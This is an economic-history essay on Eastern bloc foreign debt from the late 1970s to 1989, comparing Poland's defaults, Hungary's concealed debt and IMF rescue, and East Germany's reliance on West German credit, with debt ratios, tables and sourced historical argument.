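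Hungary and Romania are better evidence that the shock itself mattered. In May 1980 NATO judged Romania's position reasonably solid and expected no immediate problems for Hungary, but both were in difficulty within two years. Hungary relied on bank loans, so rising interest rates had already pushed up its debt service in 1978 and 1979.

Milanović argues that Volcker's higher interest rates only exposed investments that were already bad, and calls his own suggestion that Volcker ended socialism in these countries somewhat facetious. Tyson's comparison of the bloc countries with South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Mexico, Brazil and Yugoslavia partly supports his argument. She found that every country that had borrowed heavily, except South Korea, faced a debt crisis by the early 1980s. Mexico and Brazil were market economies, so a crisis did not require central planning. South Korea's export revenue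 rose by 42 per cent between 1979 and 1982, which probably explains much of its escape. Bad investments left the bloc countries without similar export growth to protect them, but many borrowers with better investments would also have struggled to pay 19 per cent interest.

### Moderate debts and small exports

The debts look manageable by the standards of today's governments. Grieveson and colleagues find that Hungary's external debt rose from about 40 per cent of GDP in the late 1970s to 75 per cent in the 1980s. Poland's passed 60 per cent by the mid-1980s. The rest of the bloc owed around 20 per cent of GDP or less.

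GDP is a poor guide to what a country can pay its foreign creditors, because most of it consists of things like housing, bus journeys and bread, which do not earn hard currency. Only Hungary had convertible exports worth more than 20 per cent of GDP. If a country's debt is 20 per cent of GDP and the interest rate is 19 per cent, interest comes to 3.8 per cent of GDP. That is nearly half of its convertible exports if they are worth 8 per cent of GDP, but less than a tenth if they are worth 40 per cent.

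By NATO's estimates, Poland's debt in 1979 was 3.3 times its annual exports to non-communist countries, Hungary's 2.4 times, East Germany's 2.2 times and Czechoslovakia's 1.1 times. Interest at 6 per cent would take 20 per cent of Poland's earnings from these exports and 7 per cent of Czechoslovakia's, while interest at 19 per cent would take 63 per cent and 21 per cent. Czechoslovakia could absorb the higher rate, but Poland had to import food, fuel and spare parts with what was left, before it repaid any principal.

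Grieveson and colleagues find that Poland's debt service in 1982 was twice its annual convertible-currency exports. In East Germany, Hungary and Yugoslavia it was close to a year's exports, and in the Soviet Union it was nearly half. These ratios are far above NATO's figures for 1979, which were 54 per cent for East Germany, 37 per cent for Hungary and 18 per cent for the Soviet Union. Part of the gap is due to higher interest rates. For the Soviet Union, NATO also counted earnings from gold, arms and services, which lowers the ratio.

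Much of the remaining gap is probably short-term debt. Grieveson and colleagues do not say whether their ratios include it, but the Hungarian figure is hard to explain otherwise. Even at an interest rate of 19 per cent, interest on a debt of 2.4 years' exports comes to about 45 per cent of annual exports. The rest would have to be principal, probably short-term, since NATO had found that Hungary's medium-term repayments were well spread out over the coming years. Such ratios commonly left out short-term principal, as the CIA's did for developing countries.

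Which ratio is better depends on whether banks are renewing short-term loans. They normally do, so a ratio that includes these loans exaggerates the burden in an ordinary year. If banks refuse, the borrower suddenly has to repay the whole amount, and the higher ratio is more realistic. This happened in 1982, when a credit squeeze caused Eastern Europe's foreign exchange reserves to drop steeply, according to the CIA. Some countries were much more exposed than others. *East European debt*, from the British parliamentary record Hansard, covers only debts to Britain but gives an idea of the range. In 1990, two-thirds of East Germany's debt to Britain was due within a year, compared with less than a fifth of Poland's.

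### The import cuts of 1981–83

Once banks stopped lending enough to cover the deficits, governments had to turn them into surpluses quickly. Research at wiiw in the mid-1980s, summarised by Grieveson and colleagues, found that the Comecon countries' joint hard-currency current account went from a deficit of $10.5 billion in 1981 to a surplus of more than $4 billion in 1983, mainly because they cut imports. The current account includes interest as well as trade. The CIA's total, which includes Yugoslavia but not the Soviet Union, also went from a deficit of $1.9 billion in 1982 to a surplus of $2.2 billion in 1983.

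Poland and Romania cut Western imports by far the most. Tyson estimates that import volume fell by about 52 per cent in Poland and 43 per cent in Romania between 1980 and 1983. East Germany's Western imports fell by only about 5 per cent up to 1982 and were well above their 1980 level by 1984. Hungary's were slightly higher in 1984 than in 1980. Hungary improved its balance largely by exporting more. The volume of its exports to non-socialist countries grew by about 21 per cent between 1980 and 1983, but their dollar value grew by only 4 per cent, because the dollar was rising and trade in other currencies was worth fewer dollars. For the same reason, dollar figures exaggerate the import cuts.

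A planned economy can easily cut imports because the state decides what to buy. But a government that saves hard currency by not buying machine tools also gives up the exports those tools would have produced. Machines from elsewhere in the bloc could not easily replace them because, as Tyson points out, Western and bloc imports complemented each other. Grieveson and colleagues add that many governments restricted imports of advanced Western technology in particular, and so missed a chance to raise productivity.

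The deep fall in Polish machinery investment fits this account well, but the falls in Hungary and Czechoslovakia fit it less well because Hungary's Western imports held up and Czechoslovakia owed little. Investment rates in the region had been falling since 1976, when planners chose to slow down, so the import cuts cannot have started the decline. In Hungary, debt probably reduced investment mainly by diverting goods to export. In Czechoslovakia, more expensive fuel is a more likely cause than debt. Grieveson and colleagues credit the country's light borrowing with keeping investment relatively high later in the decade.

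The debt figures improved partly because of exchange rates. Tyson estimates that a typical East European country owed 40 to 50 per cent of its hard-currency debt in currencies other than the dollar. The dollar's rise between 1982 and 1984 reduced the dollar value of those debts, at times by more than the countries' surpluses did. Schmidt warned in 1985 that the debtors had largely postponed their adjustment and might well face new trouble before the decade ended.

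In 1985 the East's exports to the West fell and its imports rose, according to *Zunehmende Schwierigkeiten im Ost-West-Handel* (1986), a report from the Austrian Institute of Economic Research (WIFO). The trade surplus shrank to between $2 billion and $3 billion, while interest came to more than $6 billion. Gross debt grew from $83.5 billion to about $90 billion, partly because the surplus did not cover the interest and partly because the dollar had begun to fall. Net debt rose by $10–15 billion in 1986, and wiiw economists attributed about two-thirds of that increase to exchange rates. By about 1990 the region's net debt was roughly $110 billion, according to the data company Statista. Poland owed more than a third of it, while Romania had spent the decade repaying its creditors.

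## Debt and political concession in Poland and Hungary

Poland stopped paying its Western creditors on time in 1981 and spent the rest of the decade renegotiating. Hungary never missed a payment, although by 1989 it owed nearly twice as much per person. Both countries' ruling parties negotiated with their opponents in 1989 and were out of power by the following spring, which suggests that default was not the main danger to them.

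### Polish food prices and strikes

The Polish government subsidised food heavily, and its cheap meat depended on imported feed, so raising food prices was the obvious way to save hard currency.

| Price rise | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| December 1970: meat up by nearly a fifth | Strikes in the Baltic ports, where troops killed more than forty people | Gierek replaced Władysław Gomułka as party leader and restored the old prices early in 1971 |
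| June 1976: meat up by about two-thirds | Strikes and riots in Radom and near Warsaw | The government withdrew the increase within a day |
| July 1980: dearer meat in many shops and canteens | Strikes across the country | The government accepted independent trade unions and raised wages |
| February 1982: food prices more than doubled | Little open resistance under martial law | The increase stayed |
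| February 1988: food up by about 40 per cent | Strikes in spring and August | The government raised wages, then offered Solidarity talks |

Foreign loans allowed Gierek to put off the problem. Poland's foreign debt grew 24-fold between 1970 and 1980, according to *Epilogue and Conclusion* (Komornicka 2024), the last chapter of a history of Poland's opening to the West. Komornicka estimates that about a quarter of the debt paid for consumption and the rest went into industry. The wiiw study that attributed more than a third of the debt to grain suggests a higher share for consumption, unless one counts animal feed as an industrial input.

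The industrial loans also made Poland dependent on Western parts. Polish factories could not make cars, buses or audio equipment without them, so cutting off imports would have stopped production lines as well as emptied the shops. By the late 1970s Polish experts realised that only large-scale Western support could repair the country's finances, but the Soviet Union would not let Poland join the IMF. The government went on borrowing, because asking creditors to reschedule would have meant admitting that Gierek's strategy had failed, and declaring a default would have cut off new loans.

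### The payments crisis of 1981

The strikes of 1980 removed these inhibitions. Solidarity grew to some ten million members, and Gierek lost his post. The new leaders, Stanisław Kania and General Wojciech Jaruzelski, decided to seek IMF membership and opened talks with the Paris Club, in which creditor governments negotiate jointly, and the London Club, its equivalent for banks. In March 1981 Polish bankers admitted that the country could not pay. The creditors avoided calling this a default because they feared that other debtors in Eastern Europe and Latin America would follow.

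Western governments made few economic demands. Under their agreement of 27 April, Poland could spread 90 per cent of the interest and principal due in the last eight months of 1981 over eight years. Martin wrote in *The secrets of the Polish Memorandum*, a Euromoney article that summer, that the governments wanted to give Poland breathing space and feared that a hard line would make a Soviet invasion more likely. Their main condition was political. Komornicka reports that the concessions depended on no military intervention taking place in Poland, a provision diplomats called the "tank clause".

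The banks asked for much more. In May they discussed deferring about $2.5 billion over seven and a half years, but American banks rejected the plan because Poland had not explained how it would recover. The compromise of June, which Martin describes in detail, would have required Poland to:

- hire a technical adviser acceptable to the banks;
- supply any economic information they requested, including what it owed other creditors, by which they meant the Soviet Union;
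- set up an economic group under a deputy prime minister and report to the banks every quarter.

The banks insisted on a senior politician because in May members of the Polish parliament had repudiated projections that the finance ministry had sent to the banks. The projections showed a better trade balance but assumed mass layoffs and steep price rises. With Solidarity at its strongest, nobody in Warsaw could impose the austerity these projections assumed.

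Poland had some bargaining power too. Time's *Some help from the “Club”* pointed out that the country owned few assets in the West that creditors could seize. If one bank declared a default, clauses in other loan contracts would have let the rest do the same, and all of them would have had to write off their loans. The banks preferred a weak agreement to none, but they still wanted interest. Time's *Bankers pressure Poland to pay interest on its staggering debts* reported that they demanded another $500 million before the end of 1981, and that the government had found only $150 million by early December. Cooper (1982) put Poland's borrowing that year at $11 billion, 80 per cent of which went straight back to creditors.

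### Martial law and the two groups of creditors

On 13 December 1981 Jaruzelski imposed martial law, and the president of Poland's foreign trade bank immediately wired 23 Western banks to ask for a short-term loan. Cooper reported that many bankers were initially pleased, and Komornicka finds that they took military rule as evidence that Poland was creditworthy. The banks signed a rescheduling agreement in April 1982.

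Western governments stopped most credits and deliveries to Poland and suspended talks on the $10.5 billion it owed NATO members. Poland in turn stopped paying them. It had been due to pay $2.2 billion in 1982 and $2.9 billion in 1983, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Teller window opens again for Poland*. The article quoted a West German official as saying that the boycott had hurt the governments themselves, while the banks had at least recovered some money. The sanctions failed as a way of collecting debts, and did more harm to Poland by denying it new credit.

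Martial law also let the government raise food prices, which it had tried and failed to do in 1970, 1976 and 1980. It more than doubled them in February 1982, and real wages fell by about a quarter that year. This counts against any theory that austerity in Poland required the workers' consent, since the government imposed it with soldiers on the streets and Solidarity's leaders interned.

But force could not bring back Western credit, so the government had to make political concessions. It released prisoners in stages and lifted martial law on 22 July 1983, after which Western governments agreed to resume debt talks. The United States would take part only if Poland released more prisoners, and it dropped its opposition to Polish membership of the IMF only after an amnesty in 1984. Poland joined in 1986. Komornicka argues that by then, talks with creditors required the government to show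 the opposition some tolerance.

Poland signed five debt agreements with governments and six with banks between 1981 and 1990, but the Polish study *Restrukturyzacja zadłużenia Polski do roku 1990* ("The restructuring of Poland's debt up to 1990") concludes that they only postponed payments. Gross debt rose from $21.1 billion at the end of 1979 to $39.2 billion in 1987. Much of the increase came from unpaid interest and the falling dollar, so it brought Poles few new goods.

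### From the referendum to the Round Table

In 1987 the government prepared another round of large price rises as part of a market reform, and this time it sought voters' approval first. In a referendum on 29 November, it asked them whether they supported the economic programme, knowing that it meant two or three difficult years, and whether they favoured a "deep democratisation" of political life. About two-thirds of the electorate voted, and about two-thirds of those said yes to each question. But the government's rules required a majority of the whole electorate, and the yes votes came to only 44 and 46 per cent. The defeat was humiliating in a country where official turnouts had usually approached 100 per cent.

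The Polish government raised prices anyway in February 1988, though by less than it had planned. The strikes that followed won wage increases large enough to offset the price rises. After a second wave of strikes in August, the government offered Solidarity talks.

A prominent explanation for Solidarity's legalisation is that Poland's leaders could not impose austerity without the union's support. Damage's *How Capitalism Underwrote Its Own Stability in the Cold War*, a review of a book by the historian Fritz Bartel, presents legalisation as a way to satisfy Western creditors and reduce opposition to austerity. When the party raised prices, workers struck, and the party raised wages to end the strikes. Consumption did not fall, and inflation rose. Workers might accept sacrifices they would refuse the party if a union they trusted asked for them. Jaruzelski argued in 1989 that the economy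 could not restart without Western funds, loans and postponed repayments.

Later events support this explanation. In January 1990 the Solidarity-led government, with IMF backing, freed most prices and cut subsidies. Real wages fell steeply, but workers did not strike as they had in 1980.

The price rises of 1982, imposed under martial law, are evidence against the claim that Poland's leaders needed Solidarity to carry out austerity. So are the strikes of 1988, which involved far fewer workers than those of 1980 and which Jaruzelski could probably have suppressed. But he could not have suppressed them and kept borrowing, since Poland had lost access to Western credit after the last crackdown. It is more convincing to say that the leaders needed Solidarity in order to have both austerity and Western money.

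The Round Table gave Poland's government only limited consent to austerity. Under its economic agreement, wages would rise by 80 per cent of the rate of inflation. If prices doubled, wages would rise by 80 per cent and buy 10 per cent less than before. This was a much smaller sacrifice than the one the army had imposed in 1982. If the government had wanted only consent to austerity, it would have had little reason to accept partly free elections in exchange.

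The party had other motives. Komornicka emphasises changes within the elite. Since the 1970s the officials who dealt with Western firms and banks had become indispensable, and they were less determined than the generals to preserve the regime whatever the consequences. Gorbachev's rise then made reform possible. The party also expected to stay in charge. The agreement reserved 65 per cent of the seats in the lower house for it and its allies, and everyone understood that Jaruzelski would become president. Sharing responsibility for unpopular measures while keeping control must have looked attractive. Economic weakness explains why the party wanted a partner, but its misjudgement of the voters contributed greatly to its loss of power in the summer of 1989.

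The Library of Congress's *After the Fall of Communism* goes further and calls the deepening economic crisis the proximate cause of the regime's fall. National income in 1989 was 1 per cent below its 1978 level, and inflation rose from 25 per cent in 1987 to 344 per cent in 1989. But much of that inflation came after the Round Table, when the outgoing government freed food prices in August 1989, so it cannot explain the decision to negotiate.

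### Hungary's run and its rescue by the IMF

Hungary's leaders saw the debt problem coming before outsiders did. In February 1979 the party's Politburo learned that hard-currency debt had reached $9.4 billion at the end of 1978, including $4.3 billion in short-term loans. NATO's estimate for the end of 1979 was only $8.0 billion. *Reform in Exchange for Credit?* (Germuska, 2025) draws these figures from Hungarian research and archives.

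János Kádár, party leader since 1956, asked Moscow in March 1979 for permission to join the IMF and did not get it. The IMF's *Toward Universal Membership* recounts that a Hungarian central banker, János Fekete, had been secretly meeting an IMF official for more than a decade. The government instead raised consumer prices by 16 per cent, and real wages stayed below their previous level for two or three years, according to *Double Deficit in Hungary in the 1970’s and 1980’s* (Giday, 2020). Hungary had no worker unrest like that in Radom or Gdańsk. In September 1981, after the Soviet leadership had turned down a request for another loan, the Hungarian Politburo decided to apply for IMF membership.

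The crisis came before the application was approved. In the first months of 1982, foreign banks alarmed by Poland withdrew about a billion dollars of short-term deposits from Hungary. The Hungarian authorities had done nothing new to provoke this, but any bank that expected others to withdraw had a reason to do so first.

Western institutions chose to rescue Hungary. West German banks lent $200 million in April, and the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, which serves central banks, lent $500 million during the year, expecting Hungary to join the IMF soon. Hungary joined on 6 May, by then so short of cash that China contributed $100 million towards its membership subscription. Political support also helped Hungary. The US secretary of state told Hungary's deputy prime minister, József Marjai, that the US government judged each bloc country separately and valued Hungary's reforms.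 Lefevre (2022) quotes a British official who wrote in 1983 that new bank lending to Hungary would be welcome for political reasons.

The IMF asked Hungary to devalue its currency, raise interest rates and prices, cut subsidies and reduce real incomes by 4 per cent in return for a first loan, but it did not ask for political change. The Hungarian negotiators had gone into the talks on the principle that their political and social system was unchangeable, and they kept the most unpopular measures out of the written agreement.

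The debt emergency made Kádár more flexible only briefly. In September 1983 he blocked a detailed reform plan that most of the Politburo supported. Germuska concludes that the leadership felt less need to change once the threat of bankruptcy had passed. Acute debt trouble therefore led to austerity in Hungary in 1982 but not to political concessions, and the Polish party was ruling by martial law that year. Debt may have contributed to the events of 1989, but financial weakness alone was not enough to bring about negotiation.

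### False accounts and new loans

Hungary kept its creditors' confidence partly by lying to them. By the end of 1980 the central bank's published debt figure was $2.1 billion too low, and the bank did not correct it when Hungary joined the IMF. In May 1986 the unreported debt was $2.5 billion, of which $1.5 billion was short-term. That July the Bank for International Settlements published data showing $234 million more short-term lending to Hungary than Hungary had reported. Central bank officials proposed exaggerating what foreigners owed Hungary so that its net debt would still look small.

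The deception became harder to maintain because borrowing had resumed. After 1984 Hungary let its arrangement with the IMF lapse, and in March 1985 a party congress voted for faster growth and higher living standards. The government had planned a hard-currency surplus of $300 million for 1985. By the end of November it had a deficit of $802 million, and Marjai decided to tell the IMF that it was slightly under $500 million. In 1986 the deficit reached $1.49 billion. Hungary's debt almost doubled between 1985 and 1987.

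Some of the borrowed money ended up in the Soviet Union. Giday estimates that materials and parts bought with hard currency made up 15 to 17 per cent of the value of Hungary's exports to Comecon. A factory could import a component for dollars, build it into a machine and sell the machine for roubles. Hungary ran surpluses of 545 million roubles in 1985 and 304 million in 1986. The central bank repeatedly warned the leadership that firms were turning dollar loans into useless rouble claims. Poland did something similar at the end of the decade. Its Comecon trade went from a deficit of 424 million roubles in 1987 to a surplus of 1,104 million in 1989, while its hard-currency deficit grew from $392 million to $1.9 billion.

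Helen Junz, an IMF official who visited Budapest in October 1986, found the Hungarian leaders confused. Some told her there was no hurry, others that the situation was hopeless. They agreed with her recommendations but always wanted to carry them out later and more gently, citing the political risks. She replied that the political risk of delay was already too high.

Lenders had some influence in this period, mainly by strengthening reformers against conservatives within the party. In 1985 Hungarian officials and World Bank staff drew up a table of reforms in eleven areas, which they called the "Matrix". It included a personal income tax, procedures for closing failed firms, and the separation of commercial banks from the central bank. Many of these ideas had originated in Hungary before the country joined the IMF, but Germuska argues that the reformers could not have overcome the conservatives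 without outside pressure. This seems right for banking and taxes, although the government postponed serious factory closures until 1988–89.

### Austerity and negotiation in Hungary

By the summer of 1987 Hungary could no longer get the Japanese loans it had come to rely on. That October the government borrowed DM 1 billion from West German banks, with help from the Bavarian leader Franz Josef Strauss, and went back to the IMF. IMF officials rejected gradual change. In May 1988 they approved a loan of $350 million on harsh terms, and in the same month a party conference removed Kádár. Prices rose 16 per cent that year, and real wages fell again.

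Hungarian workers did not respond as Polish workers had. Germuska points out that they lived better than Poles or East Germans and that many could make up for lower state wages with private work, so the argument that a party needed the opposition's consent for austerity is weaker for Hungary than for Poland. The Hungarian government had imposed large price rises in 1979 and 1988 without seeking anyone's consent. It may still have feared eventual unrest, but such fear is harder to document than strikes.

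The Hungarian negotiations also had less to do with the economy. The party, the opposition and a third group of official organisations met from June to September 1989, with separate committees for political and economic questions. The political committees agreed on a new constitution and free elections. The economic committees achieved little, partly because the opposition parties did not want to share responsibility for austerity before they had won any votes. The opposition knew the debt was serious but did not know its true size, and it had already ruled out suspending payments.

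Miklós Németh, a reform economist who had become prime minister in November 1988, did not tell parliament the true size of the debt until 21 November 1989, two months after the political agreement. Gross debt would reach or slightly exceed $20 billion by the end of the year. The central bank had told the IMF the truth a few weeks earlier. Germuska quotes the IMF's historian, James Boughton, as saying that accurate figures would have disqualified Hungary from several of the payments it had received in the 1980s. The false accounts had given the regime more time but left it with a larger debt.

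### The border opening and the West German credit

On 10 September 1989 Hungary's indebted government also helped bring down the East German regime by opening its border with Austria to East Germans. Hertle writes that it did so after a secret agreement with West Germany, which "in return" gave Hungary a credit of DM 500 million and promised to cover any losses if East Germany retaliated.

In an interview published by the National Security Archive, Németh says instead that his government had made up its mind before he met the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, on 25 August. Kohl asked two or three times what Hungary wanted, and Németh replied that he was not asking for money. Hungarian and West German bankers had already prepared a loan, which Hungary needed, but Németh says he asked Kohl to cancel it so that nobody would think Hungary had acted for the money. He did not want to be compared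 to Romania's leader, who had been selling exit permits for ethnic Germans.

Németh had an obvious interest in this version, but the dates support part of it. Germuska dates the DM 500 million credit to June 1989, before large numbers of East Germans had gathered in Budapest. Budapester Zeitung's *Helmut Kohl und Ungarn* (2017) quotes the historian Andreas Schmidt-Schweizer as saying that Kohl decided to support Hungarian reform in 1986. Hungary nevertheless received the money. In October, a month after the border opened, Kohl wrote to Németh that Hungary could count on DM 1 billion in all, including loans backed by two West German states.

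Hungary also had non-financial reasons to let the East Germans leave. It had joined the UN refugee convention, originally to protect people fleeing Romania, and forcing East Germans home would have embarrassed a government that was negotiating free elections. The situation was also becoming dangerous. About 600 East Germans crossed the border during a picnic on 19 August, and a few days later one died in a struggle with a border guard, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chronology of an Exodus*. A 1969 treaty obliged Hungary to stop East Germans from travelling on to the West without valid papers. Cancelling it required six months' notice, so Hungarian lawyers argued that changed circumstances allowed the government to suspend it at once, as one official told the Los Angeles Times (1989).

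The DM 500 million credit was modest. It was then worth about $260 million, little more than 1 per cent of Hungary's gross debt and roughly three months' interest. Its value to a government short of cash was greater than its size suggests, especially since the IMF had withheld a final instalment of $60–70 million in May. Still, the credit looks more like a reward for the decision, or a continuation of existing policy, than a payment that secured it. Hungary's wider dependence on West Germany probably mattered more. The government had relied on West German lenders since 1982 and had good reason to expect more help if it pleased Bonn, whether or not anyone discussed payment. The promise to cover losses from East German retaliation may have been worth more than the loan, because it removed a risk of agreeing.

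### Different debts, similar endings

Paying on time brought Hungary little new money. In 1993 the central bank calculated that the country had received only $1 billion more from its lenders than it paid them between 1973 and 1989, while interest came to $11 billion. That $1 billion combined an inflow of about $3 billion before 1979, when Kádár could spend it on investment and consumption, with an outflow of $2 billion afterwards. Giday estimates that by the 1980s Hungary needed a yearly hard-currency trade surplus of 3 to 4 per cent of GDP to stop its debt from growing.

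Poland's defaults did not ruin the country in the long run. In 1991 Western governments forgave half of Poland's communist-era debt, as The Globalist's *Freeing Poland From the Shackles of Its Debt Mountain* recounts. Hungary's new democratic government kept repaying its debt in full.

Debt put Polish leaders under pressure from strikers at home and from Western governments that wanted the strikers' union legalized. Hungarian leaders faced little unrest, but their need for new loans strengthened the reformers in their own party. Both governments ended up negotiating, which makes it more plausible that debt pushed governments towards concessions and less plausible that default or strikes were necessary.

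Comparing Poland and Hungary cannot establish how strongly debt pushed their governments toward political concessions. Both regimes lasted at least seven years after their worst payments crises, in 1981 for Poland and 1982 for Hungary. By 1989 their debts were larger, but Soviet policy had also changed, and each ruling party could see the other negotiating without Soviet intervention.

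## East Germany's debt and its dependence on West German credit

East Germany paid its Western creditors on time to the end, but in October 1989 its chief planner told the party leadership that the country was about to become insolvent. His figures left out the country's large deposits in Western banks, so the danger was smaller than it appeared, but most of the leaders did not know this. In the last weeks before the Berlin Wall opened, they looked to West Germany for a rescue, and its government asked for political reform in return.

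### Honecker's social programme

Erich Honecker, who became party leader in 1971, promised East Germans new housing, higher wages and pensions, and more goods in the shops. From 1975 the party called this the "unity of economic and social policy". In theory, people who lived better would work better, and their extra output would pay for the programme. Hertle also sees a political motive. After the Prague Spring of 1968 and the Polish strikes of 1970, the leaders hoped that consumer goods and social security would make up for their lack of legitimacy.

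The extra output fell short. Schürer, Beil and colleagues (1989) calculated the programme's cost in *Analyse der ökonomischen Lage der DDR mit Schlußfolgerungen*, a secret paper of 30 October. Historians call it the Schürer memorandum, after Gerhard Schürer, the head of the State Planning Commission. Its five signatories included the ministers of finance and foreign trade.

By their account, the state had built or renovated more than 3 million homes since 1970, enough for over half the population. It paid for them largely by neglecting industry. Productive investment, such as in factories and machinery, fell from 16.1 per cent of national income in 1970 to 9.9 per cent in 1988, while the share going to housing and other non-productive uses stayed at about 9 per cent. Industrial equipment was on average 54 per cent worn out by 1988, and construction equipment 67 per cent. Because the housing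 money went into new estates, thousands of old flats in cities such as Leipzig became uninhabitable.

East Germany covered the rest of the gap by borrowing abroad. Between 1971 and 1980 it imported 21 billion Valutamarks (VM) more from the West than it exported there. The Valutamark, the country's accounting unit for foreign trade, was worth roughly one West German mark.

In *„Unsterbliche“ DDR-Legenden?*, a polemic against the view that East Germany was bankrupt, Mai objects that its people did not consume the loans. Manufactured consumer goods made up only about 5 per cent of all imports in 1980, and the share of machinery and vehicles rose from 31 per cent that year to 37 per cent in 1988. But import shares don't measure what the borrowing made possible at home, because a government that imports machine tools on credit can put more of its own workers and materials into housing.

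Hertle (2009) reports in *Die DDR an die Sowjetunion verkaufen?* that by 1978 East Germany needed new loans to repay old ones. In 1979 the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, considered large price rises and a shift of investment towards industry, but rejected both. The Stasi, the secret police, had warned that higher prices could set off counter-revolutionary unrest.

### The credit squeeze of 1982 and the West German loans

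The payments crises in Poland and Romania led Western banks to stop lending to East Germany as well. Early in 1982 the Soviet Union also cut deliveries of the oil that East Germany had been refining and selling to the West. The government responded by exporting almost anything that would fetch hard currency, including eggs, cement, butter, bicycles, sewing machines and weapons. Officials paid little attention to whether the sales were profitable or how they reduced supplies in shops at home.

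Some officials doubted that this would be enough. In January 1982 the Stasi's economic department concluded that the country could no longer solve its problems alone. It proposed that the Soviet Union take over about 20 billion VM of the Western debt. East Germany would repay Moscow by the end of 1987 with goods worth about 30 billion VM, including interest, and would largely give up trading with the West. Hertle found no proof that the plan ever reached Honecker. Schürer called it "absolute idiocy" when he saw it more than twenty years later.

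Help came from West Germany instead. In June 1983 Honecker sent Alexander Schalck-Golodkowski, his negotiator in secret dealings with Bonn, to Strauss, the Bavarian leader. Schalck warned that East Germany would seal itself off from the West if West Germany restricted trade. West German banks then lent DM 1 billion in 1983 and DM 950 million in 1984, and the federal government guaranteed both loans. Bonn took little risk, because it paid East Germany yearly for the use of the transit routes to West Berlin and could have withheld the money if East Germany had defaulted.

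Bonn provided roughly another DM 1 billion with less publicity. It paid DM 300 million of this under a new postal agreement. The other DM 700 million or so paid for the release of 4,905 political prisoners, at some DM 95,000 each, and the emigration of more than 45,000 other people, at DM 5,000 each.

East Germany deposited most of the roughly DM 3 billion in loans in Western banks instead of spending it. The money helped mainly by showing these banks that the country had reserves, which made them willing to lend to it again. The loans increased East Germany's gross debt but not its net debt.

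The loans did not formally require concessions, but East Germany made travel easier, let more people emigrate and removed the mines and automatic guns from the border by the end of 1985. A United Nations convention already required it to remove these devices.

East Germany's dependence on West German money went well beyond the two loans. Armin Volze's 1999 study of the debt found that politically motivated payments from West Germany equalled 12 to 50 per cent of East Germany's hard-currency export earnings, according to a summary in GESIS's *List of authors*, a catalogue from a German social-science archive. No other member of the bloc had a rich neighbour with a comparable national interest in supporting its people.

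### Schalck's trading unit

Schalck also ran Kommerzielle Koordinierung (Commercial Coordination), or KoKo, a trading organisation that the government founded in 1966 to earn hard currency outside the plan. Judt's *KoKo* (2013) describes the organisation's privileges. Ordinary trading enterprises received detailed instructions and regular audits, while KoKo firms mostly just had to deliver an agreed amount of hard currency each year. KoKo could keep whatever they earned beyond that. The law treated KoKo as a foreigner for currency purposes, so it could hold and move Western money freely.

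KoKo's firms traded in oil products and chemicals, ran the Intershops, where customers paid in Western money, and took in rubbish from West Berlin and Hamburg. They also dealt in arms, smuggled technology that Western governments had embargoed, and sold antiques that the state had taken from private collectors. One firm resold the copper, oil and other goods that West Germany supplied in exchange for prisoners, a trade that brought in more than DM 3.4 billion over almost three decades. Judt argues that such business has dominated KoKo's reputation, although most of its trade was legal and ordinary.

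Schalck put KoKo's total earnings at about DM 25 billion. That is a little over DM 1 billion a year, roughly a tenth of what East Germany earned from all its exports to the West in 1989. Even so, Schalck used KoKo to build up reserves that state planners could not see.

### The Schürer memorandum

East Germany held its debt roughly steady in the early 1980s by burning lignite at home in place of heating oil and selling oil products abroad at high prices. The switch to lignite cost about 18 billion East German marks without making industry more productive, according to Mai. When oil prices fell in 1986, the export surpluses nearly disappeared. They totaled about 1 billion valuta marks (VM) from 1986 to 1988, while interest and other debt costs totaled about 13 billion.

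Within a week of taking office, Honecker's successor, Egon Krenz, asked for a frank account of the economy. Schürer and colleagues put the debt to the West at 49 billion VM, up from 2 billion in 1970. This was about four times annual exports to the West, which implies exports of around 12 billion VM. The debt-service ratio was 150 per cent, while lenders considered 25 per cent safe. Schürer and colleagues counted all repayments and interest due in the year, so the ratio appears to include short-term debt. On these figures, about 18 billion VM fell due in 1989.

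The memorandum also set out the trade surpluses that East Germany would need in order to stay solvent, and how the debt would develop if it achieved them. Rearranging the debt equation used earlier, with X as the export surplus, gives the yearly cost of the debt, rD:

rD = D(next year) − D + X

For 1990 this is 55.5 − 49 + 2.0 = 8.5 billion VM. The first two rows of the table come from the memorandum, and the last two from this calculation.

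| Billion VM | 1990 | 1991 | 1992 | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required export surplus | 2.0 | 4.6 | 6.7 | 9.2 | 10.2 | 11.3 |
| Debt at the end of the year | 55.5 | 62.0 | 63.0 | 62.0 | 60.0 | 57.0 |
| Implied cost of the debt | 8.5 | 11.1 | 7.7 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.3 |
| Cost as % of debt at start of year | 17 | 20 | 12 | 13 | 13 | 14 |

East Germany would have had to earn surpluses totaling 44 billion VM over the six years, and would still have owed 8 billion more at the end than at the beginning. The surplus required for 1995 was nearly as large as the country's total exports to the West in 1989. Schürer and colleagues saw no realistic prospect of achieving it.

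The implied costs are strangely high. Interest rates on dollar and mark loans were mostly below 10 per cent in 1989, so the figures must include more than interest. The memorandum refers to "costs and interest" without listing the costs, and does not explain why 1991 would be so much more expensive than the other years.

Just stopping the debt from rising in 1990 would have taken output worth 30 billion East German marks. Each Valutamark of extra surplus required between three and four marks of output, because East German goods sold so cheaply in the West. According to the memorandum, living standards would have had to fall by 25 to 30 per cent, which would have made the country ungovernable, and even this would not have produced enough goods that Western customers wanted.

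The figure of 25 to 30 per cent looks too high as a share of all consumption. The memorandum equates 30 billion marks with three years' planned growth in national income, which implies a national income of roughly 200 to 250 billion marks. If about four-fifths of that was consumption, 30 billion would be 15 to 20 per cent of it. A share of 25 to 30 per cent makes more sense for the goods sold to households, which were worth at most about 125 billion marks, judging by other numbers in the memorandum.

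### Gross debt, net debt and hidden reserves

In 1999 the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, published a reconstruction of East Germany's balance of payments that put net debt at the end of 1989 at only 19.9 billion VM. Judt notes that on these figures the debt peaked at 25.1 billion VM in 1982, fell until 1985 and then rose again, but stayed below its peak. Many East German officials believed throughout the 1980s that it was reaching new highs.

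Most of the gap comes from the difference between gross and net debt. Mai quotes the Bundesbank as finding that East Germany had foreign assets of 29 billion VM, which covered 59.3 per cent of its debt. Dividing 29 by 0.593 gives a gross debt of 48.9 billion, almost exactly Schürer's figure. Schürer's total was therefore about right as a measure of gross debt, but it left out East Germany's foreign assets.

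East Germany's gross and net debt diverged because the country kept borrowing money to deposit it, as it had with the loans of 1983 and 1984. The Bundesbank found that the increase in debts to banks between 1982 and 1989 roughly matched the reserves that East German banks held.

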